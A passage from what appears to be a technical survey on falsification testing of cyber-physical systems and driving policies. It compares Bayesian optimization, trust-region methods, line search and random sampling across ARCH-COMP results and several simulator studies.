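| AT52, second | 0 to 0 | Never | 74 |

The prediction works for AT2 and AT53. For AT51 in the second format, it is too short by a factor of at least four. The second format fixes the signals, so they can't explain the error, and chance probably doesn't either. Random sampling found ten failures in 205 simulations, which puts the failure probability p between about 0.02 and 0.08. Part-X's own search averaged 13 simulations to find a failure, also far more than its estimate implies.

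AT52 has the opposite error. Part-X violated the requirement in all ten runs and still estimated a failure volume of zero.

In the second format, random sampling succeeded in every run on 15 tests. Its mean fell within Part-X's predicted range on only two of them, and neither range had an upper limit. On 12 of the other 13 tests, random sampling took longer than predicted, so Part-X usually overestimated how common failures are. This is likely because it relies on its GPs' predictions for scenarios it hasn't simulated. The gear requirements have margins that jump, and a GP can easily predict failures across a whole box after seeing only a few.

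The most extreme disagreement is on AFC27, where Part-X estimated a failure volume between 0.59 and 0.73, but 15,000 random simulations produced no failures. The organizers rerun the submitted scenarios with an independent checker, which confirmed all ten of ConBO-LS's failures on this requirement and none of Part-X's ten.

Used simply as a falsifier, Part-X did very well on some of the hardest tests. It found a violation of AT1 in all ten runs of each format, after an average of 35 simulations in the first and 31 in the second. For the pacemaker in the first format, it needed 24 simulations, compared with a corrected figure of 947 for random sampling. The organizers list no random baseline for the F-16, but there Part-X found no violation in ten runs, while ConBO-LS found one in every run, after an average of 123 simulations. So two GP-based tools from the same toolbox can differ from each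 other as much as either differs from random sampling.

Counting failures in a random sample is a better way to measure a failure volume, and the sample can also serve as the surrogate's initial data.

### Tools that learn from more than the margin

Several other tools in the 2026 edition use information that ordinary BO ignores.

ARIsTEO fits a simple model that predicts the system's next outputs from its recent inputs and outputs. It searches this model for a failure and checks any it finds in the real simulation. If the failure doesn't occur there, ARIsTEO refits the model and searches again. FlexiFal searches its decision tree for branches that predict a negative margin.

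CRLFal uses reinforcement learning to choose the input piece by piece while the simulation runs, with a reward at each step for behaviour that contributes to a violation. GLLMPro prompts a large language model, GPT-5, to suggest scenarios based on the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the margins so far.

The table gives each tool's mean number of simulations in the second format, excluding failed runs. Each tool succeeded in all ten runs unless the table shows otherwise.

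| Test | Random | ARIsTEO | FlexiFal | ForeSee | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 0/10 | 0/10 | No result | 473 (8/10) | 31 | 1 |
| AT53 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75 | 1.3 | 13 | 1.7 |
| AT54 | 48 | 31 | 103 | 40 | 23 | 161 |
| AT6b | 472 | 982 (4/10) | 265 | 252 | 53 | 317 (9/10) |
| CC5 | 37 | 33 | 450 | 52 | 4.5 | 251 (7/10) |

CRLFal has the best overall record here. With a limit of 100 simulations per run, it found a failure in every run on 15 of the 16 requirements. On the other, CC4, it succeeded in eight of ten runs, while random sampling found no failure in 15,000 simulations. One advantage is that it learns from every step of a simulation, whereas a Gaussian process gets a single number at the end. It can also use the rewards at intermediate steps to identify which part of the signal mattered.

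The same approach could work for robots if the tester can change the scene during a rollout, for example by moving a pedestrian. It is less useful when all the parameters are set at the start, as in the bowl study.

GLLMPro's results depend on whether common sense suggests the failing input. In all ten runs, its first scenario violated AT1, presumably because GPT-5 could draw on the common knowledge that a car goes fastest at full throttle. On AT54 and CC5, where the failing inputs are less obvious, it did worse than random sampling. The competition's models and requirements have also been public for years, so they may have been in GPT-5's training data. A new robot policy would be a harder test, although a language model could still suggest plausible starting scenes.

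FlexiFal starts from a fixed initial data set, which wastes simulations when a requirement is easy to violate. It used 75 simulations on AT53, which random sampling violates on its first or second attempt. The initial data were worth collecting for AFC33, another fuel-control requirement, where FlexiFal found a violation in all ten runs after 170 simulations and neither random sampling nor ConBO-LS found any.

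### Changes between editions

The 2019 competition called for 50 runs of up to 300 simulations and had no random baseline. In *ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report*, Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2019) found that many problems were easy, with several tools succeeding in all 50 runs. They took this as support for the folklore that simple methods often suffice, and suggested that later editions report how often uniform random sampling succeeds.

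The 2019 edition allows a comparison between SOAR, a GP-based search that restarts when it gets stuck, and Breach, which used a simple method of another kind. Breach first tried up to 64 corner scenarios, then filled the rest of its first 100 simulations with points from a Halton sequence, and finally ran a local search from the best results. In the second format, Breach violated AFC27 after three simulations and SOAR after 70, both in all 50 runs. On AT1, SOAR succeeded in all 50 runs, after 170 simulations on average, while Breach failed in all of them. The number of corners probably explains the difference. A space with 14 parameters has 16,384 corners, so a list of 64 can easily miss the one that produces the failure. In the first format, Breach described the throttle and brake with only five control points, and it found the failure after 11 simulations.

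By 2023, the organizers had raised the limit to 1,500 simulations to better distinguish the tools on difficult problems, and had cut the number of runs to ten. The higher limit makes rare failures visible, but ten runs leave wide margins of error.

Surrogates have become more common since then. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes three tools that search an approximate model and refine it as they go: ARIsTEO, FlexiFal and FReaK. FReaK had the most striking results. It transforms the system's variables, fits a linear model of how the system evolves, and then solves for the input that would lead to the lowest margin. In the first format, it violated AT54 after 2.4 simulations on average, against a corrected figure of 4,432 for random sampling. It was also the only entrant that year to violate the requirement for a steam condenser with a neural controller,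 and it did so in all ten runs. FReaK did not take part in 2026.

A method like this requires a system whose behaviour a compact model can approximate. This is plausible for an engine or a gearbox, but much less so for a vision-language-action model, whose next action depends on a camera image.

A tool's results can also vary widely between editions. In the first format, ARIsTEO found violations of AT6b in nine of ten runs in 2023, five in 2024, five in 2025 and none in 2026. Its developers describe the same type of surrogate each year, and a fall from nine to none is far too large to be due to chance. An unreported difference in setup must have caused it, and the effect was larger than most of the gaps between tools in any single year.

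Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner in 2026 because the tools differ too much and not all of them attempted every requirement. The entrants also ran their own experiments, on different machines and with different amounts of tuning. A fairer test of Bayesian optimization would change only the optimizer and keep the model, input format and budget fixed. Some researchers have run such tests on several of these models, including tests with trust regions.

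## Experiments that vary the Bayesian optimizer

In the largest experiment that changed only the search method, the best method depended mainly on where the failures were. TuRBO, a version of Bayesian optimization (BO) that searches within a trust region, did best on problems where corners and random samples seldom exposed a failure. Plain BO had the highest success rate of the optimizers when failures were easy to find at the corners. A baseline that does not use results from past simulations found a failure in every run on most of the problems.

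### The methods

The first falsification tool to support BO introduced the method to this field in 2017. Its developers compared BO with simulated annealing and CMA-ES on industrial models. This is the study mentioned earlier, in which REMBO did about as well as CMA-ES. The models and requirements in use have changed since then.

Ramezani and colleagues published a much larger comparison in 2025, covering eight methods: plain BO, TuRBO with four acquisition settings, BO with a prior, line search, and a baseline called HCR. They ran the methods on 62 combinations of requirement and input format, with 20 runs of up to 1,000 simulations each. Most of the models came from the competition.

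HCR (hybrid corner-random) first simulates a corner scenario, where every parameter is at one of its limits, then a uniform random scenario, and keeps alternating until the corners run out. After that, it simulates only random scenarios. It uses the margins only to check for a failure.

The idea came from an odd result in *Testing Cyber-Physical Systems Using a Line-Search Falsification Method* (Ramezani, Claessen and colleagues, 2022). SNOBFIT, an optimizer that fits local surrogates, received the same margin for every scenario that passed, so the margins could not guide its search. It still did at least as well as Nelder-Mead, a classic optimizer without a surrogate, even though Nelder-Mead received informative margins. Without guidance, SNOBFIT tended to try extreme values, where many of the failures were.

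Line search uses the margins but doesn't fit a model. It draws a random line through its current scenario and extends it in both directions until at least one parameter reaches a limit. It simulates both ends and then repeatedly halves the line, keeping the more promising part. After three steps in a row without improvement, it draws a new line.

BO with a prior, or πBO, multiplies the acquisition function by

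π(x)^(β*/j)

where π(x) is the tester's guess at how likely a failure is at x, β* is the tester's confidence in that guess, and j counts the iterations. The exponent shrinks as j grows, so a wrong guess gradually loses its influence. Ramezani and colleagues favoured the edges, giving the outer quarters of each range four times the weight of the inner ones. If these weights multiply across parameters, a scenario with every parameter in an outer quarter starts with an advantage of 4^d. That is 64 for three parameters and about 10²⁴ for 40. A wrong prior then takes four times as many iterations to fade with 40 parameters as with 10.

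### Results on the hard problems

Ramezani and colleagues classify 11 problems as hard because HCR rarely or never solved them. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method found a failure. The TuRBO column shows results with the lower confidence bound, TuRBO's best acquisition setting.

| Problem | Parameters | Plain BO | BO with corner prior | TuRBO | Line search | HCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
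| AT6a | 40 | 0 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| AT6b | 40 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| AT6c | 40 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Chasing cars CC4, first format | 8 | 0 | 30 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Chasing cars CC4, second format | 40 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 10 | 0 |
| Speed or engine revs, 10 s | 10 | 0 | 90 | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Speed or engine revs, 12 s | 10 | 15 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 60 |
| Gear sequence | 10 | 0 | 35 | 25 | 25 | 30 |
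| Magnet controller | 3 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 45 | 0 |
| Signal modulator | 4 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| F-16 | 3 | 25 | 60 | 70 | 65 | 5 |
| **Mean, 11 hard problems** | | **15.9** | **40.5** | **79.5** | **64.5** | **8.6** |
| Mean, 13 easier problems | | 96.9 | 93.1 | 79.2 | 91.2 | 100 |

Ramezani and colleagues give a mean of 38.2 percent for BO with the corner prior, but their results for the individual problems average 40.5.

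Some of these gains over random sampling are large. On each AT6 problem, HCR simulated 10,000 random scenarios over its 20 runs without finding a failure. Uniform sampling would therefore need more than 3,300 simulations on average, with 95 percent confidence, while TuRBO needed 225 to 300. On the modulator, plain BO found a failure in every run, after 108 simulations on average. HCR found none in 20,000 simulations, nearly all of them random because four parameters have only 16 corners. Uniform sampling would therefore need at least 60 times as many simulations as BO on this problem.

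TuRBO's mean success rate was 71 percentage points higher than HCR's, but line search achieved 56 points of that gain without fitting a surrogate model. Line search was also about two to three times as fast as TuRBO on the AT6 problems. TuRBO's lead over line search comes almost entirely from three problems, the two versions of CC4 and the 10-second speed requirement, where the differences are too large to be due to chance.

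The corner prior behaved as expected from its formula. It was wrong for the 10-second speed requirement, which has 10 parameters, but its influence faded early enough for 90 percent of runs to succeed. On the four hard problems with 40 parameters, only one run in 80 succeeded.

The choice of acquisition function mattered mainly on one problem, the 40-parameter version of CC4. On that problem, TuRBO succeeded in 95 percent of runs with the lower confidence bound and 45 percent with Thompson sampling. With probability of improvement, it succeeded in 60 percent of runs with a target margin of −1 and in none with a margin of 0. The four settings' average success rates on the hard set ranged from 69.5 to 79.5 percent, but only from 76.5 to 79 percent when that problem was excluded.

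The target can change which scenario the search picks. Suppose the GP predicts a margin of 0.3 with an uncertainty of 0.2 for one scenario, a near miss, and a margin of 2.0 with an uncertainty of 1.2 for another. The chance of a margin below 0 is 6.7 percent for the near miss and 4.8 percent for the more uncertain scenario, so with a target of 0 the search would pick the near miss. The chance of a margin below −1 is practically zero for the near miss and 0.6 percent for the more uncertain scenario, so with a target of −1 the search would pick the latter. A target of 0 can therefore keep the search close to near misses that never become failures. A target of −1 suited CC4 because CC4's lowest margin is close to −1, but a tester wouldn't know that beforehand.

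### Why the baseline wins on the easier problems

On 13 other problems, HCR succeeded in every run, while at least one optimizer sometimes failed. HCR was the fastest method on seven of them. One requirement is that the car stay in third gear for a second at some point. HCR found a violation with its first simulation in every run, while TuRBO needed 308 simulations on average. A driver who never presses the throttle violates this requirement, and that input is a corner. HCR's success on the first simulation in every run suggests that it always starts from the same corner, probably the one with every parameter at its lower limit.

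TuRBO can miss a failure in a corner of the parameter space even when there are very few parameters. One test function has only two, and its failure region is near the corner where both are at their upper limits. Over most of the parameter space, the margin falls with distance from that corner, so a trust region that follows falling margins moves away from the failure. With the smallest failure region, TuRBO succeeded in 0 to 55 percent of runs, depending on the acquisition function, while plain BO and line search succeeded in every run.

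The magnet controller with 12 parameters gave a similar result. Its failures have at least some parameters at their limits. HCR succeeded in every run, after 83 simulations on average, and plain BO also succeeded in every run, after 283 on average. TuRBO with the lower confidence bound succeeded in only 10 percent of runs.

Ramezani and colleagues attribute plain BO's success to its tendency to try the edges of the search space. This is plausible, but some of plain BO's simulation counts look too low. All the BO methods were supposed to start with 2d random samples, which is 22 for the fuel-control model. On one fuel-control requirement, TuRBO needed 72 to 91 simulations on average, so those initial samples seldom contained a failure. Plain BO's mean was 1. Uniform sampling could not have found a failure on the first simulation in all 20 runs. Either plain BO started from specially chosen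 scenarios, or its count leaves out the initial samples. In the second case, the first scenario chosen with the surrogate failed every time, but plain BO actually needed 23 simulations, against 5 for HCR.

### What the hard set can't show

The hard set contains only problems on which HCR failed, so it can't show how often BO beats random sampling. Any method that sometimes succeeds on these problems will look good compared with HCR.

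Across the full set of 62 problems, HCR succeeded in every run on 48, and no method ever succeeded on three. On each of the 11 hard problems, at least one optimizer had a higher success rate than HCR, so a better optimizer could raise the success rate on about one problem in six. On the 48 that HCR always solved, an optimizer could only reduce the number of simulations, and HCR was faster than TuRBO with the lower confidence bound on 31 of them. These proportions describe this benchmark, not robot testing in general, especially since several of the 62 problems repeat a requirement with a different threshold.

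The selection also affects the ranking of the optimizers. Excluding every problem that HCR solves removes most of those with failures at corners, where plain BO and the corner prior do well. The remaining problems suit TuRBO, which searches mainly inside the ranges. If the 13 easier problems and the 11 hard ones count equally, TuRBO averages 79.4 percent and line search 79.0 percent. Plain BO averages 59.8 percent, hardly more than HCR's 58.1 percent.

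Leaving out the three problems that no method solved also raises every average. With them included, TuRBO's mean on the problems HCR couldn't reliably solve drops from 79.5 to 62.5 percent.

A problem can also be hard because of how the tester describes the input. AT6b is in the hard set with 40 parameters, but with eight parameters HCR found a violation in every run, after 178 simulations on average. The requirement fails only if the engine stays slow for 30 seconds, so the throttle probably has to stay low throughout. With many independent random throttle values, at least one is likely to be too high. TuRBO needed only 300 simulations with 40 parameters, but a tester could have saved nearly as many by using fewer throttle values.

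### A margin with only two values

The gear-sequence requirement is violated if the car is in first gear from 0 to 1 seconds, second gear from 2 to 4, third gear from 5 to 7 and from 8 to 10, and second gear from 12 to 15. Because a gear either matches or doesn't, the margin is −1 if the car follows this sequence exactly and 1 otherwise. A drive that matches four of the five intervals scores the same as one that matches none.

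Until a search finds a failure, every margin it has stored is 1. If the GP's prior mean is also 1, the term y − μ₀ in the formula for the predicted mean is zero, and the GP predicts a margin of 1 everywhere. Only the uncertainty varies, so the acquisition function can only choose unfamiliar scenarios. When the margin is flat, no other surrogate can do better with the same data. TuRBO finds no improvement, so it keeps shrinking its box around an arbitrary scenario until it restarts.

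The results fit this explanation. HCR succeeded in 6 of 20 runs and the best TuRBO settings in 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.51). Plain BO succeeded in none, which is significantly worse than HCR (p = 0.02), probably because it spent its simulations at the edges. If the random half of HCR found all six of its policy failures, uniform sampling alone would need about 1,500 simulations on average to find one. It would succeed in roughly half of its runs, at least as often as any of the optimizers, although six failures are too few for a precise estimate.

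Ramezani and colleagues suggest that Thompson sampling did relatively well here because it exploits known results more. But there was nothing to exploit, and probability of improvement with a target of 0 had the same success rate. Changing the margin would be a better remedy, for example by counting the seconds the car spends in the wrong gear.

Continuous quantities can also produce flat margins. Ramezani (2022), in *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulated a car with adaptive cruise control following another car in a grid of 400 scenarios, which varied the lead car's initial acceleration and later braking. When the lead car accelerated hard and then braked gently, the gap grew, so the smallest gap was always the initial one and the margin was the same across that whole region. Another way of computing the margin removed the plateau, but elsewhere it would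 lead an optimizer away from the failures.

### Changing the inputs instead of the optimizer

A later experiment compares the methods without first removing the problems that HCR solves. *On Input Generators for Cyber-Physical Systems Falsification* (Ramezani, Donzé and colleagues, 2024) tested HCR, line search, TuRBO and BO with the corner prior on 44 requirements. It used 13 kinds of input, which differed in the shape of the signal and in whether one, three or five parameters described it. Each method ran five times per requirement, or 220 times for each kind of input. The table covers seven of the 13 kinds and shows how many runs found a failure within 1,000 simulations.

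| Input shape | Parameters per signal | HCR | Line search | TuRBO | BO with corner prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square wave | 1 | 165 | 165 | 165 | 165 |
| Square wave | 3 | 185 | 207 | 214 | 204 |
| Sine wave | 1 | 135 | 140 | 125 | 139 |
| Steps | 3 | 200 | 213 | 205 | 211 |
| Steps | 5 | 195 | 213 | 208 | 209 |
| Straight lines | 3 | 160 | 180 | 180 | 178 |
| Straight lines | 5 | 180 | 205 | 203 | 195 |
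| **All 13 kinds** | | **79.5%** | **85.5%** | **84.0%** | **84.4%** |

TuRBO led HCR by 71 percentage points on the hard set but by only 4.5 here. Line search, which has no surrogate, did slightly better than both BO methods.

The input shape often mattered more than the optimizer. With three parameters per signal, HCR had 200 successes using steps, while TuRBO had 180 using straight lines. Increasing the number of parameters per signal from three to five raised TuRBO's successes from 180 to 203 for straight lines but lowered them from 214 to 209 for square waves.

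The steam condenser is the most extreme example. In the 2025 comparison, none of the eight methods found a failure on it when they described the input by 12 or 20 separate values. Ramezani and colleagues report that every optimizer they tried found one when the input was a square wave and only its period could vary. The failing input switches back and forth between its extreme values, a pattern that a square wave produces automatically but a search over separate values has to assemble.

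In a robot test, a tester could describe a pedestrian's path by a start time and a speed instead of a separate position for every second. This may make failures easier to find with any search method, but the test will miss failures that need a different kind of movement.

### A hybrid of BO and CMA-ES

*BEACON* (Yancosek and Baheri, 2024) combines BO with an idea from CMA-ES. It simulates 20 random scenarios and takes the five with the lowest margins. It then limits the search to a box that extends one standard deviation either side of the mean of those five in each parameter. It fits a GP inside the box, uses it to choose 20 more scenarios, and computes a new box from the five of those with the lowest margins. If two boxes bring no improvement, it moves to an unexplored part of the space. BEACON is therefore close to a trust-region method. It adapts the width of the box in each parameter,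 but unlike CMA-ES it doesn't estimate how parameters vary together.

BEACON and plain Bayesian optimization (BO) were compared on five systems with 4 to 11 parameters, using budgets of 100 to 500 simulations and 150 repeats per budget. BEACON had a higher violation rate in 19 of 25 comparisons. The gap was largest on two of the four-parameter systems with a budget of 100 simulations, where BEACON's rate was about 75 percent and plain BO's was about 52 percent. On the fuel-control system, which has 11 parameters, both methods' rates stayed between 15 and 16 percent at every budget.

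This violation rate differs from the falsification rate. It must be the share of simulations that failed, because the listed number of simulations per violation is one divided by the rate, such as 1.33 for 75.3 percent. It measures how many failures a search collects, not how soon it finds the first.

Some of these problems also seem too easy to test a falsifier. On the F-16 with a budget of 100, almost 90 percent of BEACON's simulations ended in a violation. If the 20 initial random samples count towards this figure, about half of them must have failed, because the other 80 can account for at most 80 percent. Uniform sampling would then find its first failure after about two simulations. Yancosek and Baheri did not compare BEACON with random sampling, and they describe the F-16 as a case where violations can be hard to find.

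In the 2025 comparison, F-16 crashes were hard to find. HCR found one in almost 20,000 simulations when only the initial roll, pitch and yaw could vary. Yancosek and Baheri used the same ranges for those angles but also varied the initial altitude and speed. The two extra parameters apparently made crashes common, presumably because an aircraft that starts low has little room to recover.

The comparison with CMA-ES is less informative because CMA-ES had no simulation limit. It had higher violation rates than BEACON's best on four of the five systems, all but the F-16, but Yancosek and Baheri emphasize that it used far more simulations. However, CMA-ES may have found its first failure very early and kept running only because it had no limit. A comparison at equal budgets would have to record when each method found its first failure.

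## Driving policies tested with Bayesian optimization

In most driving tests that compared the two methods, Bayesian optimization (BO) found more failures per simulation than random sampling. But there are few such tests, and most vary fewer than ten parameters. Several other studies report that BO succeeded but did not run a random baseline, and in one of them random sampling would probably have done at least as well. In the main test with a large scenario space, BO succeeded only after the researchers replaced the Gaussian process (GP) with another surrogate.

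### A learned policy and scenarios of 461 numbers

Osikowicz and colleagues tested the driving policy that comes with MetaDrive, an open-source simulator. The policy is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which receives simulated lidar readings and outputs steering, throttle and braking. Each scenario joins five pieces of road, such as a curve or a roundabout, and adds up to 40 other vehicles. Describing the road, the route and every vehicle takes 461 numbers.

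Each drive gets a score between 0 and 1, and the falsifier searches for the lowest. The score is the share of the route completed, times the share of time spent in the correct lane, times 0.65 for each collision with a sidewalk and 0.60 for each collision with a vehicle. A car that completes 80 percent of its route, keeps its lane 90 percent of the time and hits one vehicle scores 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 0.43. Unlike a safety margin, this score does not account for near misses, so a car that passes another with 5 cm to spare scores the same as one that keeps well clear.

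Before searching, they compared six surrogates on 1,000 random scenarios, each simulated at four frame rates. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as good as always guessing the average score, and negative for worse ones. A random forest reached 0.83, gradient boosting (another method based on decision trees) 0.60, the best linear model 0.40 and the GP −20.7.

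A figure that low suggests that the GP was predicting a score of about zero for nearly every new scenario. Always predicting zero gives an R² of −(mean/standard deviation)², which is −20.7 if, for example, the scores average 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.2. All six models used scikit-learn's default settings. The default GP has a prior mean of zero and a length scale of 1, and fitting changes neither. If vehicle positions are in metres, moving a single car by 10 m reduces the correlation between two scenarios to exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². When a new scenario is this weakly correlated with the training scenarios, the GP's prediction is close to its prior mean.

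Rescaling the inputs would fix only part of this. The encoding gives each type of road piece an integer, so type 1 counts as closer to type 2 than to type 3, though the types have no order. It also fills the empty places with −1 when a scenario has fewer than 40 vehicles. Removing one distant car therefore changes around ten numbers at once, even if the policy would never have met that car, and the kernel counts all of those changes as distance. A decision tree avoids both problems because it splits the data on one number at a time and can ignore the rest. A GP with scaled inputs, longer length scales and a kernel made for categories might do much better, so the result of −20.7 reflects the default settings more than GPs in general.

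The forest's 0.83 probably overstates how well it predicts scores. Each scenario appears in the data four times, once per frame rate, and in 92.5 percent of scenarios the frame rate hardly changed the score. If the random splits separated individual results rather than whole scenarios, almost every test result had a near-copy in the training data. The forest also trained on about 3,600 results here, whereas in the search it had to start from a few dozen at most.

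### What the forest-based search gained

Osikowicz and colleagues gave each search method a budget equal to 100 simulations at the full 60 frames per second and repeated every search 50 times. All methods chose from the same pool of 100,000 scenarios made by MetaDrive's map generator. The pool also makes BO's task easier, because the forest only has to rank realistic scenarios, not construct one from 461 numbers. A tester with no pool could do something similar by generating thousands of random scenarios, which takes little compute, and simulating only those that the surrogate ranks worst.

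Ordinary BO and random search ran every simulation at 60 frames per second. Multi-fidelity BO, the faster version described earlier, could also use 10, 20 or 30 frames per second, and a simulation at 10 took a sixth as much computation. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2022) had already used a mix of low- and high-fidelity simulations to test learned controllers.

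Random search had the highest regret throughout. Multi-fidelity BO improved on its area under the regret curve by 36.7 percent. The differences were statistically significant at all six checkpoints, with A12 effect sizes between 0.66 and 0.72, so a randomly chosen run of random search would still beat one of multi-fidelity BO about three times in ten.

Some of this gain comes from running simulations at lower frame rates, which takes less computation. Both versions of BO spent the first tenth of the budget on random scenarios, enough for 10 at full frame rate. The multi-fidelity version also picked its frame rates at random in this phase, which halved the average computation per simulation. It therefore ran about 20 scenarios and was ahead of random search before it started using its surrogate to choose them.

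Random search at 10 frames per second would have been a useful control, because it could try 600 scenarios for the same budget. If the tester wants one of the worst 0.5 percent of scenarios in the pool, 100 random draws have a 39 percent chance of including at least one, and 600 draws have a 95 percent chance. Since the frame rate rarely matters, this control might have closed much of the gap with Bayesian optimization.

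The fairest test of the surrogate would compare full-rate BO with random search, but the study reports no statistical test for that pair. It does report that the other version of BO improved on random search by 36.7 percent and on full-rate BO by 16.8 percent. These figures imply that full-rate BO reduced the area by 15 to 24 percent compared with random search, depending on how the percentages were calculated. The two versions of BO had similar final results, so full-rate BO's final result was probably also better than random search's.

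None of these figures is a count of failures. Any collision with a vehicle caps the score at 0.60, so a search can find many collisions while its regret is still well above zero. If collisions are common in the pool, all three methods may have found their first one within a few simulations.

### Early tests with a handful of parameters

Two studies from 2019 applied BO to driving scenarios. *Generating Adversarial Self-Driving Scenarios in High-Fidelity Simulators* used it to choose how other cars and pedestrians behave. In *Identification of Test Cases for Automated Driving Systems Using Bayesian Optimization*, Gangopadhyay, Khastgir and colleagues tested an automated low-speed vehicle with a pedestrian who steps out from behind parked cars. They varied the vehicle's speed (40 to 60 km/h), its braking rate (3 to 6 m/s²), and the pedestrian's speed and crossing angle.

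Ordinary BO looks for a single worst case. To find several, Gangopadhyay and colleagues cut out a box around each failure region they found and searched the remaining space. They plot 22 samples and list five collisions, but ran no random baseline. Two of the five collisions have three of the four parameters at a limit, so testing a short list of extreme settings might also have found failures quickly.

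They also concluded that braking at more than 5 m/s² would be a safe strategy, because the search found no collisions above that rate. But a car braking at 5 m/s² from 60 km/h needs 28 m to stop, and the simulated radar had a range of 15 m. The pedestrian may usually be out of the way before the car arrives, but so few guided samples are weak evidence that this part of the search space is safe.

### A success that random sampling would have matched

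Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) compared BO with an exhaustive grid search in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*. They tested a conventional motion planner, which repeatedly solves an optimization problem to decide how to follow or overtake a slower car. The planner could fail by leaving the road or by finding no solution. They report that BO found both kinds of failure with one to two orders of magnitude fewer simulations than the grid search.

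They did not run random sampling, but its expected performance can be calculated from their grid results. With three parameters (the two cars' speeds and the gap between them), the grid had 1,331 scenarios. The car left the road in 56 of them, and the planner found no solution in 52. A tester drawing scenarios from this grid at random would need on average 24 simulations to find a road departure, 26 to find a planner failure and 37 to find both.

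Bayesian optimization had up to 150 simulations per run, including 15 initial samples. With Thompson sampling as the acquisition function, all 20 runs found both kinds of failure. With probability of improvement, 7 of 20 runs missed one kind. Random sampling would miss a kind in only about 0.4 percent of 150-simulation runs. The grid may exaggerate how common these failures are, since it includes the limits of every range and many failures lie near them. But even if the failures are half as common as on the grid, random sampling would miss a kind in only 9 percent of runs.

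The version with six parameters added the car's position in its lane, the wind and the road's friction. The car ended off the road in 31 percent of the 19,800 grid scenarios, so the 30 initial samples would almost always include such a failure. The planner found no solution in 3.6 percent of the scenarios. At that rate, random sampling would find a failure of this kind after 28 simulations on average, while one BO run needed 472. Even if the true rate were half as high, random sampling would need that many simulations less than once in 5,000 runs.

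This result came from the score BO was maximizing, the car's sideways displacement from the road's centre line. When the planner found no solution, the car never moved, so the simulation recorded its starting displacement of 1.75 m, half the 3.5 m that counts as leaving the road. The GP therefore steered the search away from the scenarios it was meant to find. Awasthi and colleagues largely solved the problem by alternating between two scores, the displacement and whether the planner had found a solution.

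The comparison with the grid is correct, but an exhaustive grid is a very weak baseline, because random sampling would also have needed hundreds of times fewer simulations than the larger grid's 19,800.

### Two parameters and a clear win

The best evidence for a GP comes from a test with a very small search space. In *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation*, Mondelli, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a conventional planner that had to change lanes on a highway near one other car. A learned traffic simulator called ProSim drove the other car towards a goal while reacting to the planner. The falsifier chose only the goal's position on the road, so it needed just two numbers to represent a whole manoeuvre.

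The paper compared Bayesian optimization with a Sobol sequence in three starting arrangements, with 75 simulations for each method. The collision counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Other car's starting position | Collisions, Sobol | Collisions, BO |
|---|---|---|
| In front | 0 | 12 |
| Front right | 9 | 26 |
| Behind | 2 | 16 |
| **Total of 225** | **11** | **54** |

BO found almost five times as many collisions as Sobol sampling. Its scenarios were about as varied, judged by the average distance between the other car's paths, so it was not just repeating one crash. BO started without random samples, so the surrogate influenced nearly every choice.

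The problem suited a GP very well. It had two continuous parameters, and the score, the smallest distance between the cars, usually changes gradually as the goal moves. The planner also had a systematic weakness. It assumed that other cars would hold their lane and speed, so it tended to collide when the car ahead braked or the car behind overtook it. Each of these two cases corresponds to a connected region of goals.

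Mondelli and colleagues do not report when each search found its first collision, and they seem to have run each method only once per arrangement. Repeating the runs could change the individual counts a lot, though probably not the overall direction of the results.

This design keeps the dimension low by having a learned simulator fill in the details, but the falsifier can find only failures that ProSim's drivers would cause. Mondelli and colleagues note that this excludes failures caused by drunk or distracted drivers.

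### Samplers inside VerifAI

The VerifAI toolkit offers several samplers, which should make a fair comparison easy because a tester can change the sampler and leave everything else alone. It works with Scenic, a programming language for describing families of scenarios, such as a car approaching a junction at some speed between 5 and 15 m/s. VerifAI's *Search Techniques* lists two samplers that ignore past results (uniform random and Halton) and three that use them (cross-entropy, simulated annealing and BO).

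The *cross-entropy* sampler divides each parameter's range into equal buckets and gradually favours the buckets that have produced failures. A later addition, the *bandit* sampler, also gives a bonus to buckets it has rarely tried. After t simulations, it rates a bucket that it has tried T times as

share of failures + √(2 ln t / T)

Suppose t is 100. A bucket that failed in 10 of 20 tries gets 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18. A bucket with no failures in two tries gets 0 + 2.15 = 2.15, so the sampler tries the less-tested bucket next.

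Both samplers treat each parameter separately. That keeps them fast with many parameters, since doubling the number of parameters only doubles the number of buckets. But they can't learn which combinations of parameter values are dangerous. If crashes happen when a slow car meets a fast pedestrian or a fast car meets a slow pedestrian, every bucket may look equally dangerous, while a GP could in principle tell the combinations apart.

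*Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared three of these samplers on seven traffic scenarios in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Each run lasted 30 minutes, and a failure meant that the centres of two vehicles came within 5 m of each other. Cross-entropy found the most failures, the bandit sampler slightly fewer, and Halton sampling the fewest. The bandit sampler's failures were more spread out than those of cross-entropy. The experiment did not include BO or uniform random sampling.

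Running five simulators in parallel multiplied the number of simulations completed in 30 minutes by 2.7 to 5.0, depending on the scenario.

Another experiment shows how much the score matters. Five vehicles approach a junction, and the tester searches for a drive in which the policy comes too close to all five. The cross-entropy method found none when only that complete failure counted. The bandit sampler tracked the five distances separately and built up from partial failures. Given a priority order among the vehicles, it found scenarios that violated four of the five distance requirements with one simulator, and all five with parallel simulators.

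*D4+* (2025) used both BO and cross-entropy from the same toolkit to search for adversarial driving manoeuvres.

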